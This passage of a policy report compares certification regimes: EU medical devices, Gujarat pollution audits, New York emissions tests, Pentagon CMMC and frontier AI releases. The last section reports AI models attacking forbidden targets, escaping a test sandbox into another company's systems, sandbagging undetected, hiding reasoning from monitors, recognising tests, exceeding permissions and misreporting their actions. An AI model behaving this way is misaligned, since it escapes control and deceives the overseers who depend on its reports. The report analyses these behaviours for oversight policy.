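That argument is flawed because PIP would have looked like a consistently compliant company for most of the fraud. Ruptured implants eventually exposed it. Certifiers who wait for such signals find the fraud after it has hurt people, while a surprise visit that can happen to any company may deter it. The current minimum isn't a heavy burden either, since a company that cheated for ten years would expect about two such visits. Certifiers could reasonably visit low-risk manufacturers less often, but an honest record shouldn't reduce the chance of a visit to zero.

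The proposal would also let the Commission or the group of national authorities call for an extra review of any device that gave them serious cause for concern. Today that power covers only certain high-risk devices.

Notified bodies said the proposed changes would increase the risk to public health, according to *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk* (Yeo, 2026). Team-NB, the certifiers' association, offers an alternative in *Proposal for risk adaptive surveillance system* (2026), in which the frequency of routine audits, surprise audits and file checks would depend on risk. Certifiers sell audits, so their objections deserve some suspicion, but manufacturers have at least as much to gain from fewer audits.

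The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. The committee wants certifiers to rely more on earlier audits, including those from other member states, and wants some product updates to go ahead without a full new assessment. The full Parliament planned to vote in mid-December and could then start negotiating with the member states.

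### Do devices that Europe approves first cause more trouble?

Hwang and colleagues (2016) compared the two systems in a BMJ study of 309 new heart, orthopedic and neurological devices that received European certification between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 (27%) of the 232 devices marketed first or only in Europe had had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 that the FDA had let onto the market first. After adjusting for the type of device, the size of the company and other factors, they estimated that the European-first devices had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.2.

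The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of private certification. Manufacturers choose where to launch, and they may well take their most novel and least proven devices to Europe first because it requires less evidence. Europe at the time required proof of safety and performance, while the FDA also required proof that a high-risk device helped patients. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of who judged the evidence with the effect of the different standards of evidence, as comparisons of European and American cars do. The FDA also benefits from ruling second, because a manufacturer can fix or abandon a device that shows a fault in European patients before the FDA rules on it.

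In return, European patients got devices sooner. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, studied ten kinds of heart and vascular treatment and found that Europe had authorized them three to seven years before the United States. Only 7 of the 27 European-certified devices also had FDA approval, though Americans presumably lost nothing by going without some of the others.

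The delay sometimes did patients serious harm. In 2007, Europe certified replacement heart valves that doctors insert through a catheter, but the FDA did not approve one until November 2011. In a randomized trial of patients too ill for open-heart surgery, 31% of those who received such a valve died within a year, compared with 51% of those who received standard care. For every 100 such patients who went without the valve, about 20 more died within a year than would have with it. A count of alerts and recalls would not include these deaths, because it measures only harm from devices that reached patients.

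### The FDA's outside reviewers

The FDA also has a small third-party review program, which Congress created in 1997 to speed up 510(k) decisions. A manufacturer with an eligible device can choose an accredited company to do the main review. The company sends the file and a recommendation to the FDA, which makes the final decision and aims to do so within 30 days.

Few manufacturers use the third-party review program. 510k Database's *Third-Party Review*, an unofficial tally, counts between 54 and 68 third-party applications a year from 2022 to 2025. Third-party applications make up about 2% of all 510(k) applications since 1980, but the program did not exist for 17 of those years. A parallel program for factory inspections also saw little use at first. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, found that accredited organizations had carried out very few inspections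 on their own.

According to the tally, outside review typically shortens the process, but the FDA spent years repeating much of the reviewers' work. In an agreement with the industry that took effect in October 2017, it promised to stop doing so routinely. The FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status* explains that the agency publishes how long applications take and how often it puts them on hold for each reviewer with at least five completed submissions. Frequent holds may point to poor reviews, but neither figure shows how often a reviewer recommends a device that the FDA's own staff would have refused. The FDA could measure this by repeating a random sample of reviews in full.

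Without such a check, the FDA can repeat every review, but then the manufacturer pays for outside help and saves little time. If the FDA instead accepts every recommendation, the decision passes to a reviewer that the manufacturer chose and paid, as in Europe.

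## An experiment in Gujarat: auditors paid by the firms they audit

PIP chose and paid the certifier that missed its industrial silicone, but that case can't show whether the payment made any difference. To find out, someone would have to change who hires and pays the auditor at some firms but not others, and then check the auditors' work.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It is the main randomized evidence on certifiers' conflicts of interest. The auditors didn't issue certificates, but they reported whether a plant's emissions were within the legal limits, which is a kind of compliance finding.

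### How plants bought their audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, as 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) recounts. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring the most polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

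The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to requalify every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

The prices suggest that many auditors didn't do the work. Auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees (about $800) if the auditor took and analyzed all the required samples. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, and both plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator considered the audits unreliable and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them, but lost.

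### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Teams from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and tested for the same pollutants in the same places.

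In the second year, the researchers also tied the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant, scaled the difference by how much that pollutant normally varied, and averaged the results. Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading will sometimes be higher than the college's and sometimes lower. Averaging tends to cancel out these differences, but not those of an auditor who always understates pollution.

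Checking even one reading in five can also deter auditors from falsifying many readings. If the colleges pick readings independently, an auditor who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance that the colleges will check none of them.

### How far the reports were from the truth

The false reporting was clearest for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. At plants under the old rules, 73% of the readings auditors reported were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. When the colleges re-measured, 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

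Honest readings could also bunch just below a limit if plants spent just enough on pollution control to comply, or if the regulator had set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. But then the colleges' readings would have bunched there too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring a low one.

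Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% there. The new rules also didn't address missing reports. Each year, 26% to 36% of plants in each group filed no audit, and the worst polluters may have been among them.

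Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones. This is strong evidence that the arrangement, rather than a few dishonest firms, caused the false reporting. Stricter vetting of auditors would probably have achieved little, because the same firms reported more honestly when the plant no longer chose them and someone checked their work.

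### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the other group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28% and describes it as covering air and water. But in the original results, nearly all of the reduction came from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

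The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that these readings are genuine, because the same plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

Pollution fell, but the share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and had started far above the limits. The limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, was 30 milligrams per liter, but the colleges' readings averaged 191 at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment.

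Accurate reports exposed the dirtiest plants to the greatest risk of punishment. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit. A plant that far over could buy a report showing it as compliant under the old rules, but risked losing its electricity under the new ones. If the regulator had been unable or unwilling to punish plants, the reports might have become more accurate without any reduction in pollution.

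Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The cost figure includes pollution-control equipment but not its operating costs. They also warn that the results might fade over a longer period if, for example, the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### Which change did the work

The experiment gives a credible estimate of the combined effect of the four changes, because the plants that got them were chosen at random. It can't estimate the effect of each change as reliably, because the researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately and expected some to be useless alone.

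The evidence about the individual parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Nobody randomized the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing is consistent with an effect of the bonus. Tentative evidence suggests that re-measurement also mattered. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges checked some plants under the old rules, where auditors had no reason to expect it. Auditors who had recently been checked then reported more accurately at other plants under the old rules.

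The higher fee alone probably wasn't enough. It was about 21,000 rupees above the old average price, but doing the work properly cost auditors about 26,000 more than skipping the measurements. Without checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers. A plant can also still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, but re-measurement makes the bribe more expensive because the auditor now risks losing future work.

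### When customers can choose a lenient tester

New York State fixes the price of vehicle emissions tests, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, but lets drivers choose which private garage does them. Repairs are worth much more to a garage than tests, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the garage the following year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles of a facility raised a car's chance of passing by 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for its model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Since 93% of cars passed, each additional competitor led to passes for roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The paper estimates that local competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes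 over the four years.

Garages don't choose their locations at random, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't definitively show that competition caused the leniency. But the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a city or a utility, didn't pass more cars when other garages were nearby. Competition also didn't raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. The effect of competition was about four times as strong at garages in their first year of testing, when they most needed customers.

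The effect was also concentrated in cars from before the 2001 model year, whose test was easier to manipulate. A mechanic could erase a car's stored fault codes, and the rules let older cars take the test with more self-checks incomplete. The estimated effect was close to zero for newer cars. A test that is hard to manipulate may therefore protect the public even when customers choose the tester.

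The figure of 39,000 includes only the extra passes associated with nearby rivals. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed.

New York's experience is also a warning against adopting only the fixed fee from Gujarat's package. If garages can't compete on price, leniency is one of the few ways left to attract customers. A fixed fee is much safer if the customer can't choose the tester.

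### What Gujarat kept and what it left out

A regulator can introduce random assignment, a fixed fee and a central pool by administrative rule, provided there are enough qualified auditors. Re-measurement also requires someone independent who can repeat the test, money to pay for it, and access to the plant without notice. The accuracy bonus depends on re-measurement, because otherwise nobody knows which auditors were accurate.

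Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-measurement in 2012, but needed the High Court's permission, which came in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. According to 3ie, however, the regulator hadn't introduced on-site re-measurement as of 2019, and its officials only reviewed the auditors' reports. A former official said the regulator had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the others for later. 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may be the reason.

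The experiment didn't test this reduced package, so we can't assume that it would also cut false reports by 80%. Gujarat also gave up the colleges' readings, which had exposed the false reports and were the best way to find out whether the package works. J-PAL reports that some plants in the state now have devices that send the regulator live readings of particulate emissions. Auditors' visits to those plants matter less for that pollutant, but someone still has to check that the devices work and haven't been tampered with.

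India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. They leave fees to later government guidelines, as Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's prevails, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. This rule could work much like re-measurement if officials visited plants often and unpredictably, but a former head of one state's regulator told Mongabay India that state regulators are severely short of staff.

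Pollution audits are unusually easy to check by re-measuring. Collecting and analyzing the samples for a plant's audit cost about $400 and produced numbers that could be compared with legal limits. A regulator could have tested PIP's implants similarly. It would have been harder to recheck Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds, and honest experts might have disagreed about how to design the test. When rechecking is expensive or its results are open to dispute, a regulator has to rely more on controlling who chooses and pays the certifier.

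Random assignment is also harder for complicated products. *Outsider Oversight* suggests similar remedies for AI audits, with a regulator choosing the auditor or a central fund paying it, but a certifier may need months to understand a large company's product. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. An auditor could then use what it learned in several audits, but it and the company would also have more time to become comfortable with each other.

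## Defense contractors: from self-declared to verified cybersecurity

Companies that build parts for the US military keep drawings, specifications and other sensitive files on their own computers, where foreign spies can try to steal them. The government calls much of this material "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but is restricted in who may see it. Since the end of 2017, the Department of Defense (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration) has required contractors that hold such information to meet 110 security requirements, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes as NIST SP 800-171. The requirements include asking for a second proof of identity at login, fixing known software flaws and reviewing records of who used the system.

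For years, according to ClearanceJobs (2026), contractors certified themselves just by promising to follow the rules. From late 2020 they also had to score themselves and enter the result in a department database. A perfect score is 110, and each unmet requirement lowers it by one, three or five points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

### Declared and actual security

The department's inspector general published audits in 2019 and 2022 that each examined about ten contractors. Some contractors didn't require strong passwords or a second proof of identity, and some left known weaknesses unfixed. The samples were small and not random, so the results can't show what share of all contractors fell short. But the contractors were already supposed to have these basic measures in place.

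The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows how wrong a score could be. The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but an outside consultant put it at −142 in July 2022. According to the Justice Department, the company corrected its score in the database in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Companies that end up in a fraud case are presumably worse than average.

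The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits private assessors for the department, calls self-assessment a failed method and says contractors underreported or misreported their compliance. It gives no figures, and it would lose its role if self-assessment worked. Its own experience is more informative. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it found its self-assessments less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It explains that IT staff who report a gap to management may be reporting their own failure.

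An executive can therefore sign a false declaration in good faith, much as Boeing's chief project engineer said he approved the MCAS redesign without knowing its dangers.

### Three levels of certification

In 2020 the department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The original plan had five levels and required an outside assessment of every contractor. A revision in 2021 cut the levels to three and let more companies assess themselves.

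| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Who assesses under the full program | Who assesses during the 2026 pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited private firm or, for some contracts, the contractor, every three years | The contractor, every three years |
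| 3 | The most sensitive controlled unclassified information | 134 | The department, after a private firm has certified the contractor at Level 2 | Nobody, for new requirements |

The department meant self-assessment to be rare at Level 2. When it issued the program's rules in 2024, it estimated that about 4,000 companies could assess themselves at that level, while about 76,600 would need a private assessor. It estimated that about 1,500 would need Level 3.

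At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. At Level 2, the company's status lapses without this affirmation, according to the Department of War. A Level 2 company can get conditional status with some requirements unmet, but it must meet them within 180 days.

The rules also bar assessors from assessing a company they helped prepare for certification in the previous three years. Otherwise an assessor could judge its own work, or hint that companies that buy its advice will pass. But the contractor still chooses and pays its assessor, as device makers do in Europe. The Cyber AB presents this as an advantage, because a contractor can hire an assessor from an online marketplace without official permission.

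The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this is risky. The department has some protection, because its own staff first assess the security of each private assessment firm, and the firms must upload their results to a government system. Neither step would reveal that an assessor was lenient with a particular client. The department could detect such leniency by having its Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, which already does this kind of work, repeat a random sample of assessments.

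### Paying for a false statement

The False Claims Act lets the government sue anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and recover three times its losses plus penalties. An employee who knows about the fraud can file the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000.

On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced that two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, would pay $13 million in a settlement. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they had billed for work while knowing that they didn't meet the security requirements in their contracts. It also alleged that they had stored protected files with a cloud provider without making sure it was secure enough, and had submitted inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement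 With Defense Contractors* (2026) points out that the government didn't allege that anyone had stolen anything.

This kind of liability avoids a difficulty in Shavell's model, where a firm pays only if someone is harmed and sues. Stolen drawings may never surface, and if they do, it may be impossible to tell which supplier lost them. Under the False Claims Act, the government can sue over the false statement itself, and the reward for whistleblowers makes a lawsuit more likely.

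However, the Act covers only companies that knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. A company that never closely examines its own security is harder to sue than one with a consultant's report in its files, which gives companies a reason not to check. The cases are also slow. The ILC settlement came almost nine years after the earliest alleged violations.

The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment failed even though the Act was supposed to deter false claims. That is a fair point about the past, but the Justice Department only began its campaign against contractors' cybersecurity fraud in late 2021, and a few large settlements may make executives more careful. The Pentagon now relies on them to be careful. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* (2026) observes that enforcement depends more on accurate self-assessments since the Pentagon suspended outside ones.

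### The phase that did not begin

The department planned to introduce the program in four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and required self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 was due to begin a year later and would have required private assessments at Level 2 for applicable contracts. Level 3 would have followed in 2027 and full implementation in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

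On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 and appointed a task force to review the program. In a September 3 memo, the department ordered contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from contracts and solicitations. Phase 2 did not begin on November 10, and the pause was still in force when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the program on November 18. By then, the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

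Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, justified the suspension partly by citing "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", according to MeriTalk. In August 2026 there were just over 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors. They had certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025, less than 3% of the 76,600 the department expected to need a private assessor.

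That percentage overstates the shortage, because most contractors didn't need a certificate yet and many had no reason to hurry. The workload once the program is fully in force is a better measure. Certificates last three years, so assessors would have to do about 25,500 assessments a year. The rules require at least three assessors per assessment, so 1,100 assessors make about 370 teams. Each team would have to complete around 70 assessments a year, or more than one a week. With two assessors per team, as The Cyber AB proposes, each team would still have to complete 46 a year.

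The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. It blames part of the bottleneck on government background checks, which take several months, although assessors rarely need to see sensitive information. Europe had a similar shortage of medical device certifiers. The pause could make the shortage of cybersecurity assessors worse. Assessors without clients will find other work, and the department would have to persuade people to train for a market it has already closed once.

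### What certification costs

Cost estimates differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The department's 2024 rule put a private Level 2 assessment at about $105,000 for a small company over three years, including preparation and the annual affirmations. It left out the cost of the security measures because contractors had been required to have them since 2017. When the department announced the suspension, it cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for small companies that need an outside assessment and $388,600 for those that can assess themselves, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

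If the two groups of companies are similar, self-assessment still costs about two-thirds as much as outside certification. PreVeil, which sells security software to contractors, puts the assessor's own fee at $30,000 to $50,000 for a small or medium-sized company, less than a tenth of the Small Business Administration's figure. The pause therefore saves contractors only part of the cost, by removing the check on whether they spent the rest properly.

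### The small contractors' objections

At the House hearing on November 18, Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, testified that the company had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. That is almost $40,000 per employee. A large contractor can spread the cost of its security staff and paperwork over thousands of employees.

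The witnesses also complained that the department marks information inconsistently, so a company that can't tell which few files are sensitive may have to protect the whole package. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports testimony from Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, about the effect on her suppliers. A shop that heat-treats metal parts needs the engineering drawing, and nobody can black out the sensitive information without removing details the shop needs. If the shop can't afford to meet the security requirements, the military may lose a supplier that is hard to replace.

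The department accepts much of this. According to Davies, more than half of the about 1,100 companies and organizations that responded to its request for comments supported the pause, though those with complaints were probably more likely to respond. She also criticizes the program for protecting data while ignoring the machines on the factory floor, DefenseScoop reports. But the department says contractors must still meet all 110 requirements, which it will enforce through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments.

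The Cyber AB replies that about 80% of assessment firms are small businesses and have met the same requirements. This shows that small companies can meet them, but cybersecurity firms are not typical small companies, because they already employ people with the expertise that a machine shop has to buy.

Clearer marking looks like the better remedy. Fewer companies would need Level 2, and those that no longer needed it would save the cost of the security measures as well as the assessor's fee. Lattie told the subcommittee that the task force had reached the same conclusion. He and another witness also suggested secure online workspaces, where a small supplier could open a sensitive file without building a system to store it.

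The suspension may change less than it seems, because large contractors can still demand certificates from their suppliers. In a survey by Redspin, a cybersecurity company whose vice president is a certified assessor, only 23.3% of large contractors were relaxing their requirements, and 39.5% hadn't decided. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2% of respondents were still working toward certification or already had it. Redspin has an interest in that result, and companies that care about certification may have been more willing to answer.

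### A certificate for something that keeps changing

A cybersecurity assessment of a contractor can be out of date within months. The contractor's network changes whenever someone adds a cloud service, installs a program or hires a new employee, and its security also depends on people keeping up routines such as weekly log reviews. An airliner's approved design, by contrast, stays the same until the manufacturer gets a change approved.

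Davies makes this criticism herself. She wants a program that relies less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). But the pause replaced private assessments with Level 2 self-assessments, which also check contractors at a single point in time and are still required only every three years.

The full program handles change by requiring an annual affirmation and a complete new assessment after any significant change to a certified network. The Cyber AB warns that the reassessment rule discourages companies from improving their security. At PreVeil's prices, a company that made one significant change a year would pay $90,000 to $150,000 for assessments over three years, instead of $30,000 to $50,000.

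The Cyber AB would let assessors examine only what has changed, and would reduce the burden on companies that monitor their systems continuously. Both ideas seem sensible for routine updates. But someone has to decide what a change affects, and Boeing failed to reassess MCAS when it gave the system more power. If a contractor makes that decision alone, it is again certifying much of its own security. Automatic monitoring can show that a computer has the latest security update, but it will miss any computer that nobody connected to the monitoring system.

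Dividing contractors into levels lets the department assign its scarce assessors to the most important information, and governments could do the same with AI releases. However, the department introduced the levels in the wrong order, beginning with self-assessment, which changed the least, and scheduling Level 3 for 2027. When it stopped after the first phase, its most sensitive unclassified information still lacked the new government assessments. About 1,500 companies were expected to need Level 3, and private assessors have already certified more companies than that. The department could probably have started with those 1,500 and extended outside assessment to the others as the number of assessors grew.

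## Frontier AI releases in 2026: the developer decides

Developers of frontier AI models decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, and no regulator in the United States or Europe has to approve the model before it goes on sale. In most cases the developers also write the standard, whereas a defense contractor that assesses its own cybersecurity has to meet requirements that somebody else wrote.

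### From threshold to system card

Each large developer works from its own safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets capability thresholds for them. The company promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

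Before a release, the company's staff test the model and judge whether it has reached a threshold. If it has, they judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The company then publishes a "system card", a report on the tests and safeguards. The card resembles the file an aircraft maker sends to the FAA, except that nobody has to accept it before customers get the model.

The same company therefore writes the standard, produces the evidence, judges it and approves the release. Outsiders sometimes contribute evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their role as confirming the company's safety claims or adding evidence to them, so the decision stays with OpenAI.

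### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways a model can meet the "critical" threshold in the company's framework. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

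Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, it also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model.

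That finding went against OpenAI's commercial interest, and the evidence for it is strong because a working attack on a well-protected system is hard to dismiss. The second judgment, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", is much harder to check because OpenAI's announcement gives no numerical threshold for what counts as sufficient.

In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safety training, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made five would have a 36% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds other safeguards beyond the model's refusals. OpenAI, which sells the model, decided that the combination was good enough.

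OpenAI did accept some delays and restrictions. In July, its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back larger training runs for longer. It limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop a suspicious task. These safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

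OpenAI released the model on September 3, two days after the designation and on the same day it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so outsiders had no time to study the full evidence first. On September 9 OpenAI added warnings to the card about how much its tests could establish and removed a chart that it thought confusing. On September 22 it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. A regulator that reviewed the card before release could have raised some of these points in time to affect the release decision.

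### When a model behaves differently under test

OpenAI also had to judge Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend. In one test, the company gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort setting, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

As the system card acknowledges, a result of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. A limited number of checks can easily miss rare misbehavior, just as it can miss rare defects in Boeing's aircraft, and customers will give the model far more tasks than any test includes.

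OpenAI also simulated how Astra would handle more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehavior by examining the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before acting. The same system card reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and puts less incriminating information in it, so some of the apparent improvement could come from reasoning that reveals less. The forbidden-target test is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts what the model did.

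A model may also recognize that it is being tested. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”*, which draws on the Guardian, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such awareness in about 13% of one set of automated tests in 2025. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will be too favorable. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to do this, but an AI model could learn to do it in training without anyone intending it, so a developer could publish misleading results in good faith.

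OpenAI's testers also told Astra to underperform on purpose, and it did so without the monitors detecting it. This makes it harder to trust a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to.

A model's score may depend on how testers count what it did, even when everyone can see what it did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, the scoring rule alone would have determined whether Sol crossed it. Under current arrangements, the developer would choose that rule.

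### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra before its release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol or the older GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorization. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

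OpenAI's forbidden-target test had ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Both results can be right, since a model may respect one kind of boundary and ignore another. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is difficult to learn much from such tests about how models behave in other settings (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). Anyone who relied on OpenAI's tests alone would have thought Astra clearly the safer model, and AISI's result became public only on September 28, more than three weeks after the release.

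AISI had also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and in six hours its experts found a universal method for getting around them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Similarly, FAA officials made a decision about the 737 MAX's MCAS knowing only an earlier version of it. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release, which seems fair with respect to the final safeguards.

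Outside tests often don't examine the product that customers will use. Some cybersecurity evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do (OpenAI, 2026). That is sensible for judging whether a model has reached a threshold, but the safeguards need a separate test. Lowered safeguards also make testing riskier. Two of OpenAI's outside testing partners reported incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of a test.

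### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

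The model was also better than its predecessor at persisting with difficult tasks, Mint reports. Customers want persistence in an agent, but a persistent model may be more likely to ignore a restriction that blocks its task. OpenAI gave up a more useful product for a safety reason, just before its annual developer conference.

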